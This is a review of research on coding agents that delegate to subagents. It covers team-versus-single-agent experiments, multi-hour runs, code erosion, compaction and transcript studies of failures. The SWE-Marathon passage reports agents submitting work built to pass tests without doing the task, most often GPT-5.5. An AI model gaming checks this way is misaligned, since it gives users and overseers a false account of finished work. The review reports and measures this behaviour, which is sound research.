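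The table gives scores out of 1, averaged over three runs per task. The main agent was always GPT-5.6 Sol, and it waited for its subagents to finish.

| Setup | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, short prompt | 0.521 | $0.24 |
| Single agent, full prompt | 0.577 | $0.38 |
| Sol subagents, short prompt | 0.618 | $1.28 |
| Sol subagents for planning | 0.634 | $1.12 |
| Sol subagents for all three stages | 0.631 | $2.29 |
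| Luna subagents for planning | 0.601 | $0.40 |
| Luna subagents for implementation | 0.564 | $0.43 |

The full prompt alone raised the single agent's score by 5.6 points for 14 cents. With the short prompt, adding subagents raised the score by 9.7 points for $1.04. Giving the full prompt only to the agents with subagents would have made gains from its advice look like gains from delegation.

Delegating only the planning worked as well as delegating everything, at half the cost. A cheaper model could also do the planning. GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol, and a Sol agent with Luna planners scored 2.4 points more than Sol alone at nearly the same cost (two cents more). When Luna wrote the code instead, the score fell below the single agent's. Lyu and colleagues also tried Luna subagents, without restricting what they did, and those runs scored below the single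 agent on both benchmarks.

Larger teams showed the same difference between planning and implementation. Each Luna planner ran the reference program about seven times, so more planners gathered more information, and the score kept rising up to 16 planners. Adding implementers beyond four did not raise the score further. Their assignments got shorter, Luna wrote a larger share of the code, and the main agent did no more final checking for 16 modules than for two.

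This fits the probe-sentence result, since in both experiments GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it learned more about the reference program before writing its own. The advantage of planning may not carry over to jobs that come with a plan. Commit0-Lite gives the agent the file layout, empty functions and tests for 16 Python libraries, and delegating the implementation worked best there in most settings. The benchmark is small, and the strongest models already solve most of it.

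Samway and colleagues found the largest gains from delegation on easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues found them on hard ones. The length of the runs may explain the difference. Samway and colleagues set the models to medium reasoning effort, and a single Sol agent stopped after about two minutes and 20 tool calls. At that point, an easy program probably still has many behaviours for subagents to discover. In Lyu and colleagues' longer runs, a single agent has already dealt with most of an easy program, so hard programs have more room for improvement.

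The teams also had higher budgets than the single agents, and Samway and colleagues didn't test a single agent with the same budget as a team. Lyu and colleagues report that the same model, working alone at a much higher reasoning setting, passed 76.2% of tests for $5.69 per task, while none of Samway and colleagues' teams scored above 0.64. The two task samples differ, but higher reasoning effort is a serious alternative to more agents.

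### Equal effort across kinds of work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, which differed in whether there was a coordinator and whether the other agents could talk to each other. They set the same maximum number of total steps in advance for the single agent and for each team, so each team member got fewer steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six benchmarks.

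Whether delegating helped depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can research separate sources in parallel, every kind of team scored higher than the single agent, by 57% to 81%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, teams scored 39% to 70% lower. Some teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost instantly.

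On SWE-bench Verified, the teams scored 2% to 15% below the single agent. Each combination of model and team attempted only 20 of the benchmark's tasks, and the models are now old. But Li and colleagues' newer results for Claude Code and Kimi Code on the same benchmark are also negative.

Kim and colleagues' best-known finding is that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves little to improve, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. Li and colleagues' data fit this threshold poorly. Claude Code got worse with subagents on RepoZero, where it had solved 42.7% of tasks alone, and better on NL2Repo, where it had solved 57.7%. The threshold is best read as an average over the models and benchmarks that Kim and colleagues tested. The statistical model behind it explains 37% of the variation in performance,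 although it correctly predicts the best arrangement in 87% of cases held back for testing.

Teams also fail to help some weaker agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared a single agent with a team on customer-service tasks. Under one fixed simulation of the user, the single agent did better at every level of ability tested. Users reveal what they need turn by turn, so a coordinator can't divide the job in advance. The coordinator in this experiment also couldn't see descriptions of the tools that its database agent used, and the database agent carried out only 25% of the coordinator's data-change orders as issued.

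### Dividing code by its dependencies

Software falls between financial research and the Minecraft tasks, because some files are nearly independent and others have to match in detail. In the online shop, the discount and pricing code must round prices the same way, while the code that sends emails depends little on either. If two agents write the discount and pricing code separately, they may have to redo their work when the parts don't fit.

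Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, turn this into a calculation. For a division of the files *P*, they minimise

*T*(*P*) = *W*(*P*) + *αC*(*P*)

*W* is the length of the longest chain of work that must be done in sequence, either because one agent does it all or because one file depends on another. *C* is the total strength of the links between files that belong to different agents, and *α* sets how much those links count. Moving from a single agent to one agent per file reduces *W*, which starts out large, but raises *C* from zero to its maximum.

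The Co-Coder system first has a model outline the project, listing what each file will define and import. It sets aside files that nearly everything uses and files that join many parts, then groups the rest so that closely linked files go to the same agent. An agent can start on a file as soon as the files it depends on are ready. At the end, a main agent runs the tests and sends each failure to the agent responsible for the file involved.

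Yang and colleagues compared it with other arrangements on 28 Python projects, always using GPT-5 mini, a small model. These are the averages for the 18 larger projects:

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20.1% | 46 minutes | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 minutes | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's agent teams | 16.3% | 11 minutes | $0.38 |
| Co-Coder | 34.1% | 22 minutes | $0.67 |

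Co-Coder, which delegates, scored higher than the single agent in less time and at lower cost, so the comparison needs no adjustment for spending. On the ten smaller projects, it passed 68.1% of tests, compared with 56.8% for the single agent, and again cost less. The gain tended to be larger in projects with more links per file (a correlation of 0.65 across 16 projects).

Assigning one agent to each file cost 60% more than using a single agent and scored only 3.2 points higher, mostly because files written at the same time didn't fit together. Co-Coder changes both how files are grouped and how the work is scheduled, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Claude Code may have done poorly partly because it ran on another company's model. Li and colleagues avoided such pairings because a model's training may fit it to its own harness. A method that helps GPT-5 mini,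 which passed a fifth of the tests when working alone, may help less with a model that can keep a whole project consistent by itself.

### Separate copies and merging

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested giving each subagent an isolated copy of the repository, with a set procedure for merging changes. Each subagent runs the relevant tests before submitting its changes, and the main agent merges them into the main version. If a submission causes a conflict, the subagent that made it has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict.

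| Benchmark and model | Score, single agent | Score, with subagents | Cost, single agent | Cost, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | $3.3 | $6.5 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | $1.1 | $2.6 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | $2.8 | $4.7 |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | $1.9 | $8.1 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | $1.6 | $4.5 |
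| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | $2.5 | $7.3 |

PaperBench asks agents to reproduce the code of a research paper. Scores rose with subagents in all six comparisons, but the gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points in Geng and Neubig's abstract are for MiniMax 2.5, which scored lowest on both benchmarks when working alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 6 points at two to four times the cost. Runs with subagents also took longer in every case, more than twice as long for Claude on Commit0-Lite.

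Geng and Neubig also doubled the single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps, which brought only marginal improvements and sometimes lowered the score. This makes it less likely that extra effort alone explains the gains from delegation, though an agent that declares itself finished early doesn't use the extra steps. Lyu and colleagues' probe sentence affected when the agent stopped and what it checked first, which may be why the agent achieved more.

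Separate copies don't prevent mismatches between the parts, but tests that run the whole program after each merge can catch them. Both benchmarks reward getting the parts to work together. The main comparison changes the division of work, the separate copies and the merging at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Waiting, messages and team size

In Samway and colleagues' experiment, a main agent that kept working while its subagents ran took 2.6 minutes with the short prompt, compared with 6.5 for one that waited. But it scored about 6 points lower. In the runs they inspected, it often acted on partial results or ended the task before its subagents had finished. Telling it to collect every report first removed the difference in score.

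Letting agents message each other while they worked didn't change Sol teams' scores, and it lowered all-Luna teams' scores by 4 to 7 points. In Sol teams with full instructions, 84% of messages went from subagents to the main agent, which was going to receive their reports anyway. About half of the messages Luna subagents tried to send failed, often because they were addressed to an agent that didn't exist.

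Raising the limit on subagents from five to twenty also brought no clear improvement, and in most settings it raised the cost by 5% to 17%. Main agents mostly started new subagents instead of giving more work to existing ones. Samway and colleagues describe a much larger system from 2026, Agensh, in which agents organise themselves. It ran up to 128 agents on each of the five hardest ProgramBench tasks and 1,024 on one task. Lyu and colleagues cite other recent work in which more agents did not consistently improve results.

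### Training models to delegate

Models given the same tools and prompts differ widely in how much they delegate and how much they gain from it. In Samway and colleagues' runs with the short prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 started fewer than one subagent per task on average and gained nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 started three or four and scored the same or lower at about twice the cost. On a smaller set of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 with full instructions gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times the cost. Lyu and colleagues found that on two hard tasks in Claude Code, Opus 5.5 delegated but Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 never did, although the prompt allowed it.

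In January 2026, Moonshot AI described using reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 to run subagents in parallel. The main agent tended to do all the work itself, so early in training Moonshot gave it an extra reward for starting parallel subagents. Moonshot then shifted the reward towards completing the task. It trained only the main agent and kept the subagents fixed, which avoided having to decide whether a failure came from a bad plan or from bad work on one part of it.

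Moonshot AI's results for this feature mainly concerned web search, where the parts of a job rarely have to fit together as closely as the parts of a program. A reward for starting subagents could also teach a model to delegate when it shouldn't. To find out whether such training helps with software, researchers would have to test a model on the same coding tasks before and after the training, at equal cost, and include short tasks that the model should do alone.

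## Experiments on runs of many hours or many successive changes

In a single job that lasts many hours, the agent usually knows the requirements from the start, but its conversation becomes too long for its context window. In a chain of changes, the agent can start each step in a fresh session, but it has to build on design decisions it made before it knew what would come next.

### Jobs of two to ten hours

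*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 large jobs, such as writing a C compiler, building a working copy of the chat service Slack, or translating Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, into another programming language. An expert would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each job. The agents had between two and ten hours, and the researchers didn't tell them the limit. Most jobs came with some visible checks, but stricter hidden checks decided the score. Thirteen combinations of model and harness attempted each job five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. The models went up to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

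Runs that used more tokens did not succeed more often. Within each job, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. This is partly because an agent that has succeeded can stop. Many long runs also got stuck repeating the same tool call, and one agent in the open-source harness Terminus 2 did so 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% to 3.2% as these streaks got longer.

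GPT-5.5 read the transcripts of 526 failed runs and assigned each failure a main cause. In 42% the code didn't work, in 31% time ran out, and in 15% the agent had tried to cheat the tests. GPT-5.5 also found signs of inadequate checking in all but two of the runs, so we can't use that finding to identify which failures better checking would have prevented.

Of the 1,300 runs, 10.2% ended with a submission meant to pass the tests without doing the task. The rate was 26.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The benchmark's extra safeguards caught every one of these submissions that the researchers identified, but few ordinary projects have such safeguards.

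Training for long runs seems to help even small models. *Marathoner* (2026) reports that a nine-billion-parameter model trained specifically for long runs did better on SWE-Marathon than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger general model.

### Twenty hours on one program

Lyu and colleagues ordinarily ended a run when the agent declared the task complete, but they also tested runs that the agent couldn't end early. Whenever it stopped, it received a message with the time left and a request to keep comparing its program with the reference program on new inputs.

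They did this for three ProgramBench tasks: delta, which displays the differences between files; lightningcss, which compresses web style sheets; and solar, a compiler for the programming language Solidity. A single agent had up to 20 hours. A main agent with up to 20 subagents at a time usually had four, because it spends several times as much per hour, and its prompt told it to divide the work aggressively. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

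| Task | Tests passed, single agent | Time and cost | Tests passed, with subagents | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delta | 75.2% | 20.0 hours, $260 | 91.5% | 8.5 hours, $1,201 |
| lightningcss | 77.1% | 18.2 hours, $435 | 77.7% | 4.0 hours, $269 |
| solar | 66.4% | 8.4 hours, $128 | 46.0% | 4.0 hours, $73 |

At equal cost, subagents did clearly better on delta (84.0% against 75.2% at $260) and clearly worse on solar. The gap on lightningcss was small enough to be due to chance.

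The researchers chose these tasks instead of sampling them. They picked delta because subagents had helped most there, and picked the other two from hard tasks on which a single agent had passed about half the tests. Most comparisons also rest on only one or two runs per setup. The extended runs are therefore useful for seeing the ways long runs fail, but not for estimating how often they fail.

Single agents made most of their progress early. On delta, the agent passed 706 of 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and 714 after 20. At six hours, its output matched the reference program's on all 34 examples supplied with the task. It later wrote a program to generate random inputs and began fixing the differences from the reference program that they revealed. In the last six hours, such fixes made up 79% of its rounds of editing and testing. Rounds in that period added an average of 0.006 passing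 hidden tests each, compared with 0.69 in the first six hours.

Many of the tests the agent still failed were for features it had almost stopped trying, such as showing who last changed each line. It could have used the reference program to find those faults at any time, but it kept running the program on the wrong inputs.

Claude Opus 5.5 also slowed down in Claude Code. Its score on delta stayed at 74.8% for almost five of its eight hours while it wrote about 2,800 more lines, then rose by 3.6 points after a three-line fix. Its working time depended on the stated limit. With an eight-hour limit, it first stopped by itself after 463 minutes on delta and 478 on solar. With a four-hour limit, it either stopped after 233 to 236 minutes or didn't stop by itself. How long this agent runs is therefore a poor sign of how thoroughly it has checked its work.

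Giving agents tests to run helped much more than giving them extra hours. In four-hour runs on sqlparse, a Python library from NL2Repo, the researchers gave agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored them on the other 368. A single agent passed 86.7% of these, compared with 71.5% when it had no tests to run. Agents with subagents passed 86.1% and 87.0%, compared with 82.0% without tests, so delegation no longer gave an advantage once agents had tests.

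### Fresh sessions and resumed ones

A single agent may slow down because it has run out of things it can fix or because its conversation is hindering it. To find out which, Lyu and colleagues took the single agent's code after 8 to 12 hours and continued from it in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation, which Codex compacted as usual. In the other, it started a fresh session every three hours and worked from the code the last session had left. They tried both on all three tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

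In all six comparisons, the fresh session gained more in the first hour, though with GPT-5.6 Sol its lead was only 0.3 to 0.7 points. In five of them, the two versions ended with similar scores.

The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on delta. After 8.2 hours, the program passed 776 of its 949 tests, and the agent's notes listed one open item, the colouring of source code in various languages. In the next hour, 52 of the resumed session's 55 comparisons with the reference program were about colouring, but only one of the 173 failing tests involved colouring. Six hours later, the program still passed the same tests.

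Two fresh sessions started from the same code. They read the notes and the manual, then wrote new scripts that compared many options and styles. In the first hour, the fresh sessions checked 37 and 22 features and passed 19 and 48 more tests, while the resumed session checked 6 features. When total spending reached $153, the two chains of fresh sessions stood at 91.7% and 89.3%, and the resumed session at 82.5%.

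Subagents also start with an empty conversation, so the researchers tested whether a new team, starting from the same code, would do better than the chain of fresh sessions. The team improved the program sooner but cost more. At equal cost, it did about as well as the chain with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1.5 points worse with GPT-6.1 Sol. So at this stage of a job, a user can get most of the benefit of subagents by clearing the conversation.

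Fresh sessions did not always let the single agent catch up with the team. With GPT-5.6 Sol on delta, it stayed at least 5.5 points below the team at equal cost, with or without them. Its program was a single file of 7,728 lines, while the team's had 22 files. Lyu and colleagues suspect that the single file made further work harder. That is plausible, but on lightningcss the single agent with the same model also wrote one file and scored about as well as the team.

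### How one edit breaks other features

Scores in the extended runs sometimes fell sharply. Most of the drops that the researchers could explain came from an edit to code that every input passes through, usually a new error check that also rejected valid inputs. The researchers call drops with this kind of cause coupling breaks.

On solar, about an hour into a run with subagents, when the compiler passed 50.4% of its tests, the main agent added a faulty rule to the code that reads the input. The rule rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line, which loads another file, contains such a string, so the compiler rejected any program that imported a file. The agent then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs that couldn't trigger the rule. About 20 minutes later, it added a rule about names that also rejected valid programs, and again its stored tests didn't reveal the problem.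 By minute 90, the compiler was failing 160 tests that it had passed at minute 60, and 157 of them still failed at the end of the run.

Lyu and colleagues then gave the broken program to four new sessions, two with subagents and two without. All four wrote their own multi-line programs, ran into the line-break check within 4 to 38 minutes and corrected it. The model easily found the fault once it tried a new kind of input.

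Coupling breaks made up 15 of the 22 breaks with a known cause in runs with subagents, and 15 of the 27 in single-agent runs. In 14 of the 15 coupling breaks in runs with subagents, the agent ran its own tests after the edit, but no test used an input that the new code rejected. Only 6 of those 15 involved code written by a subagent, so most were not failures to fit together code written by different agents.

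Rerunning a large set of stored tests gave limited protection. In a related analysis of 12 runs with subagents, at least one hidden test stopped passing in 36% of cases after such a rerun and in 42% without one. Lyu and colleagues recommend testing with new inputs instead.

Newer models may reduce temporary breaks in single-agent runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, these breaks occurred 0.27 times per hour in single-agent runs and 0.32 in runs with subagents. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the rates were 0.05 and 0.33. But runs with subagents get more work done per hour, so the hourly rates overstate how much more often they break something per edit.

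Two of 30 extended runs with subagents ended with the worst outcome, a program that doesn't build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. In one run on delta, the main agent merged a subagent's copy into the program's only source file and left the conflict markers in. The difference in failures may be due to chance, since two failures placed at random among these 68 runs would both land in runs with subagents about one time in five. The count of 38 also can't include every single-agent run in the study, because MiniMax-M3, working alone in Claude Code, finished one run with a program that had stopped building after 135 minutes.

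Parts can also fail to fit because no agent is responsible for the connection between them. In an extra test, GPT-5.6 Sol had to build an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two further features, one for debugging and one for pausing and resuming functions, had to read the call stack, where the core records which functions are running. The main agent hadn't provided access to the call stack, and no subagent had the job of adding it. A single agent passed 94.5% of the tests in four hours, and the team passed 90.1% in two. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed, 69 needed the call stack.

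### Extending one's own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requirements that arrive one at a time. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight steps. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later steps add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic fixes. An agent that wrote the first version for Python alone has to rewrite much of it at the second step. The agent keeps its code from step to step but not the conversation, and it never sees the tests.

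None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all current and earlier tests in 14.8% of the 196 steps. Without the tests from earlier steps, it passed 28.1%, so in nearly half of the steps where the new behaviour was right, some older requirement failed. The agent had either never met that requirement or broken it since. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of the main features in 66.8% of steps, so most of its failures were in details and unusual cases.

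Newer model versions did not always score higher on the strict measure. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 scored 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2%, while the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 9.7% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 14.8% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark dates from March 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

Across all models, the share of steps where the main features worked fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, and the average cost of a step more than doubled. The later steps may be harder, or the agent's own code may have become harder to extend. Each step began in a fresh session, so a growing conversation can't explain these changes.

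To measure the state of the code, the researchers gave each function a weight:

*weight* = *complexity* × √*lines*

Complexity here is one plus the number of branches in the function. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of complexity 20 with 100 lines, which has a weight of 200, and ten functions of complexity 4 with 25 lines each, which together also have a weight of 200. Its erosion is 50%. If the agent adds the next feature by expanding the big function to complexity 30 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 64%.

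Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. Over eight steps of one problem, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 to 240 lines because the agent kept pasting in nearly identical branches for new options. Average erosion was 68% in the agents' code and 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose five times as fast per step in the agents' code as it did per recorded change in the typical project. This comparison of speeds is unfair to the agents because each of their steps adds a feature, while a recorded change in a real project can be a few lines. The comparison of average erosion doesn't have this problem, but it compares small new programs with maintained ones.

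Orlanski and colleagues then tried two prompts meant to produce better code. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other required a written plan before any coding.

| Model | Prompt | Steps solved | Erosion | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 64% | $0.66 |
| | Habits to avoid | 11.2% | 42% | $0.73 |
| | Written plan | 8.2% | 55% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 51% | $0.72 |
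| | Habits to avoid | 9.2% | 28% | $0.90 |
| | Written plan | 9.7% | 39% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 49% | $1.51 |
| | Habits to avoid | 9.2% | 21% | $1.68 |
| | Written plan | 8.2% | 29% | $1.61 |

Both prompts made the code cleaner from the start but mostly didn't stop it from getting worse at each step. In this experiment, cleaner code also didn't help agents solve more steps. When given the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5 produced less than half as much erosion but solved 18 steps instead of 29. Erosion may still matter to people who read the code, or over chains longer than eight steps.

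### Finished work that breaks later

*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tracks whether agents keep finished work intact. Its 112 tasks are divided into more than 5,300 units, some of which depend on others. The tasks come from series of merged pull requests, university programming projects, and research code that built on earlier research. The agent gets all the requirements at the start. During the run, the scoring system repeatedly tests copies of the code. Once a unit passes, the system keeps running its tests to detect later edits that break it.

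Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, resolving 17.0% of the tasks by itself and 25.0% when an outer loop sent it back to unfinished work. University projects accounted for most of the successes. On the series of real pull requests, the closest of the three sources to ordinary development, Opus 4.7 resolved only one of 29 tasks without the outer loop, and most other combinations of model and harness resolved none.

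Agents in Claude Code broke 7.1% of the tests that their code had already passed, and those in Codex broke 4.8%. In the simple harness mini-SWE-agent, the figure was 0.2%, but those agents had finished little that they could break. The agents wrote 11 to 28 tests per task on average, compared with 44 in the original suites, so they often had no test of their own that would detect a regression. The scoring system didn't report regressions to them either. A team that reruns every test after each change would probably catch more regressions.

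*EvoClaw* (2026), a benchmark by Deng and colleagues, tests agents on 98 milestones from the histories of existing projects, with the agents' code carrying over from one milestone to the next. According to a summary by Orlanski and colleagues, pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

### Building on code that an agent wrote

In all of these benchmarks, the agent builds only on its own code, so the results can't show whether it does worse on later steps because they are harder or because the code is worse. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested the effect of the code with pairs of related changes. An agent made the second change, starting from either an agent's or a human's version of the first. Across four benchmarks and four leading models, agents more often did worse when they started from agent code. The size of the effect varied with the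 model and the kind of task.

Standard measures of code quality did not explain the difference well, which fits the SlopCodeBench result that much cleaner code didn't raise the number of solved steps. The clearest sign in the code was that the agent's version of the first change behaved slightly differently from the human version. This suggests that a user who wants later changes to succeed should check exactly what the current code does before tidying it up.

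The researchers expect the harm to compound over longer chains, but they tested only two steps and didn't test how well people build on agent code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied merged pull requests from five coding agents and found that the agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance. An average for "agent code" may therefore be a poor guide to the code from a particular product.

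### Compaction, forgetting and written notes

Models in SWE-Marathon read 36.3 billion tokens and wrote only 0.19 billion, because the harness resends the conversation with every call. Compaction reduces the number of tokens read but risks losing details.

In SWE-Marathon's runs with Terminus 2, none of the 71 runs with a summarised conversation succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. This doesn't show that compaction caused the failures, because Terminus 2 summarises a conversation only after it fills the context, which is more likely when the job is hard or the agent is already stuck.

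Experiments that change only the method of compaction are more informative. *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method kept performance steady across several benchmarks, harnesses and models while cutting the cost of rereading stored text by up to 90%. The savings can pay for more attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, going to three compacted attempts with Kimi K2.6 raised the score by 10.5 points and cost 1.9 times as much as one attempt with the full conversation.

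Even perfect compaction would not have helped the agent that got stuck on delta with GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex compacted its conversation 15 times, and each summary recorded exactly which generated input the agent was working on. The agent kept its place in its plan, but following the plan was no longer improving the program.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), Tan, Zhou and colleagues periodically deleted the agents' conversations and search records, including the plan, and kept only the best solution so far. Combined with a team of agents that exchanged messages, this gave the best result on all four discovery tasks, up to 15% better than parallel agents with the same budget. The method needs a reliable way to tell which solution is best. A software project whose tests miss many faults may not have one, so the agent could keep the wrong version and lose the record of any problems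 it had found in it.

Restarting often is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues also ran the Ralph loop, which starts the agent afresh on whatever work remains, and it resolved only 7.8% of tasks. Claude Code's scripted subagents resolved 24.1%, but the two ran on different models, so the gap doesn't measure the value of either method.

An agent that forgets its conversation depends on its written plans and notes, and the evidence on whether these help is mixed. In SlopCodeBench, all three models solved fewer steps when they were required to make a plan. In LoopsBench, agents had to record which units depended on which, and even the best plans missed some dependencies. On delta, GPT-6.1 Sol's fresh sessions used the existing notes to get started quickly, while the resumed session spent hours on the one open item in its notes. To measure this effect, researchers would have to start fresh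 sessions from the same code with and without the notes.

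## Transcript studies of how delegation fails and when it helps

Scores show whether a run with subagents ended better or worse than one without, but not what happened during the run. In transcript studies, people read the full record of each run, note what went wrong, and label each problem from a shared list.

Li and colleagues labelled failure patterns in all 1,062 of their runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could use subagents. Two annotators first read 50 runs and listed the failure patterns they saw. Two of three annotators then labelled each run independently and recorded their reasons. They discussed disagreements, and a senior author settled those that remained.

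The annotators' agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck. If two people agree on a share *p*ₒ of cases, and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For example, if annotators would agree on 35% of cases by chance but agree on 85%, their kappa is 0.77. This is good agreement, so the labels mean roughly the same thing to different readers. It doesn't show that the labels explain the failures, because the annotators could see each run's test results, and two people who know that a run failed may settle on the same wrong explanation.

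### The seqtk run minute by minute

Kimi Code's attempt to rebuild seqtk, which passed 92 of 440 tests, is the study's main illustration.

| Minute | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 17.5 | The main agent tries out the reference program. It writes the code that reads sequence files, a dispatcher that sends each command to the right code, and a build script. |
| 17.5 | It hands out the commands to 20 subagents at once. |
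| 22.3 | The subagent for the command listhet reports that it has finished. |
| 26.7 | The subagent for split reports that it has finished. |
| 26.7 to 40 | The other 18 subagents keep working. The main agent makes no tool calls. |
| 40 | The deadline ends the run. |

The subagent responsible for a command called seq never wrote its code, so a test that used this command got the reply "unrecognized command".

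By minute 26.7, the main agent had two finished commands and 13 minutes left, enough time to check what existed and write something for the most important gaps. But it could not use that time because it was still waiting for the whole batch. It would have had to plan for the deadline before minute 17.5, for example by sending out the most important commands in a smaller batch.

### Four kinds of failure

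Li and colleagues found 804 instances of 28 failure patterns, spread over 650 runs. They group the patterns into four categories:

| Category | Share of instances | Most common pattern | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing the work | 28.5% | Delegation uses up the time or budget | 19.2% |
| Managing the work while it runs | 29.0% | Subagents stop before they have finished | 15.9% |
| Passing on context | 9.3% | A new subagent repeats a failed attempt | 3.1% |
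| Shared files and merging | 33.2% | One agent overwrites files that another has written for delivery | 14.9% |

The most common patterns in the first, second and fourth rows account for exactly half of all instances.

**Dividing the work.** When Kimi Code had to build a Python library called verifiers, it assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a mock client to five subagents but didn't assign the core module to any of them. One subagent reported that the missing classes made it impossible to test the whole package, which then passed no official tests. A similar gap left Lyu and colleagues' Lua interpreter without access to its call stack. Unassigned parts account for only 2.0% of the instances, and a main agent could catch many of them by comparing its assignments with the list of required parts before it starts any subagents.

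Too much delegation is far more common. Claude Code had to rebuild tailspin, a program that highlights log files. The main agent began the new program while subagents investigated ten areas of the original's behaviour, and then it started further subagents to criticise the findings. This continued until the deadline, when the program still didn't build. Kimi Code failed similarly on the same program. It used 17 subagents to investigate and none to write code, ran out of time while planning the implementation, and passed none of the 785 tests.

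In a transcript, this pattern shows up as many reports and few edits to the program. Limiting the rounds of investigation would help, as would requiring a basic version to build before any wide exploration begins. The tailspin runs don't show that delegating investigation is a mistake. Delegated planning raised scores in Samway and colleagues' experiment, although each planner explored only briefly.

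When a run ends before its subagents finish, the transcript contains assignments with no final report. The remedy is to tell the main agent how much time is left and to give subagents a deadline well before its own. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Google's harness Gemini CLI also gives a subagent that reaches its deadline one last turn to produce output. That extra turn alone would not have saved the seqtk run, because the subagents' two-hour limit was much longer than the 40-minute run.

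Another 5.2% of the instances are failures that no agent follows up on. While Claude Code was translating the canonicaljson library, a subagent was searching for inputs that the argument parsing would handle wrongly. A limit on model requests interrupted the search, and the main agent neither restarted it nor took it over. The translation passed 147 of 148 tests. A harness could prevent such losses by tracking unfinished assignments and showing them to the main agent before it finishes.

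**Passing on context.** In Kimi Code's version of python-fsutil, a library for working with files, one subagent wrote a function that returned file permissions as an integer, but the subagent writing the tests expected text such as "755". Other tests assumed different function parameters from those in the code. The first joint test run had nine failures, which the main agent had to resolve. Both subagents had clear file assignments, but neither had a complete description of the interface they shared.

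The most common pattern in this category is a retry that starts from scratch. On one task from the geometry library Clipper, Claude Code relaunched a stalled design assignment with the same brief, and each new subagent reread the source and repeated the same experiments. After four attempts, the main agent reached the deadline with a settings file but no program. This pattern appears in the transcript as a series of nearly identical briefs. The remedy is for each new brief to include what the last attempt found and ask for something narrower.

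Longer briefs are not always better, though. On another task, a Claude Code script built an 80,000-character brief from up to 60 findings per investigation. The subagent that received it investigated everything again and was interrupted before writing the required file.

The category's small share may understate the problem, because annotators can notice a missing requirement only if they know it belonged in the brief. An overwritten file is easier to notice because it leaves a visible trace.

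**Shared files and merging.** Codex had a different problem with the same Clipper task. After the main agent wrote and built the program, a subagent replaced two of its files with versions that used a different layout. The main agent noticed and reconciled the two designs, and the result passed the official test. The sign of this problem in a transcript is that a file has changed since an agent last read it, and that agent didn't make the change.

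Giving each file a single author or each subagent its own copy of the repository prevents most such collisions. A simpler option is to let only the main agent write code. *Delegent* (2026) gives Claude Code a standing instruction to delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. It also instructs the main agent to check any fact that a fix depends on, because subagents' reports can be wrong. The drawback is that agents no longer write parts of the program in parallel.

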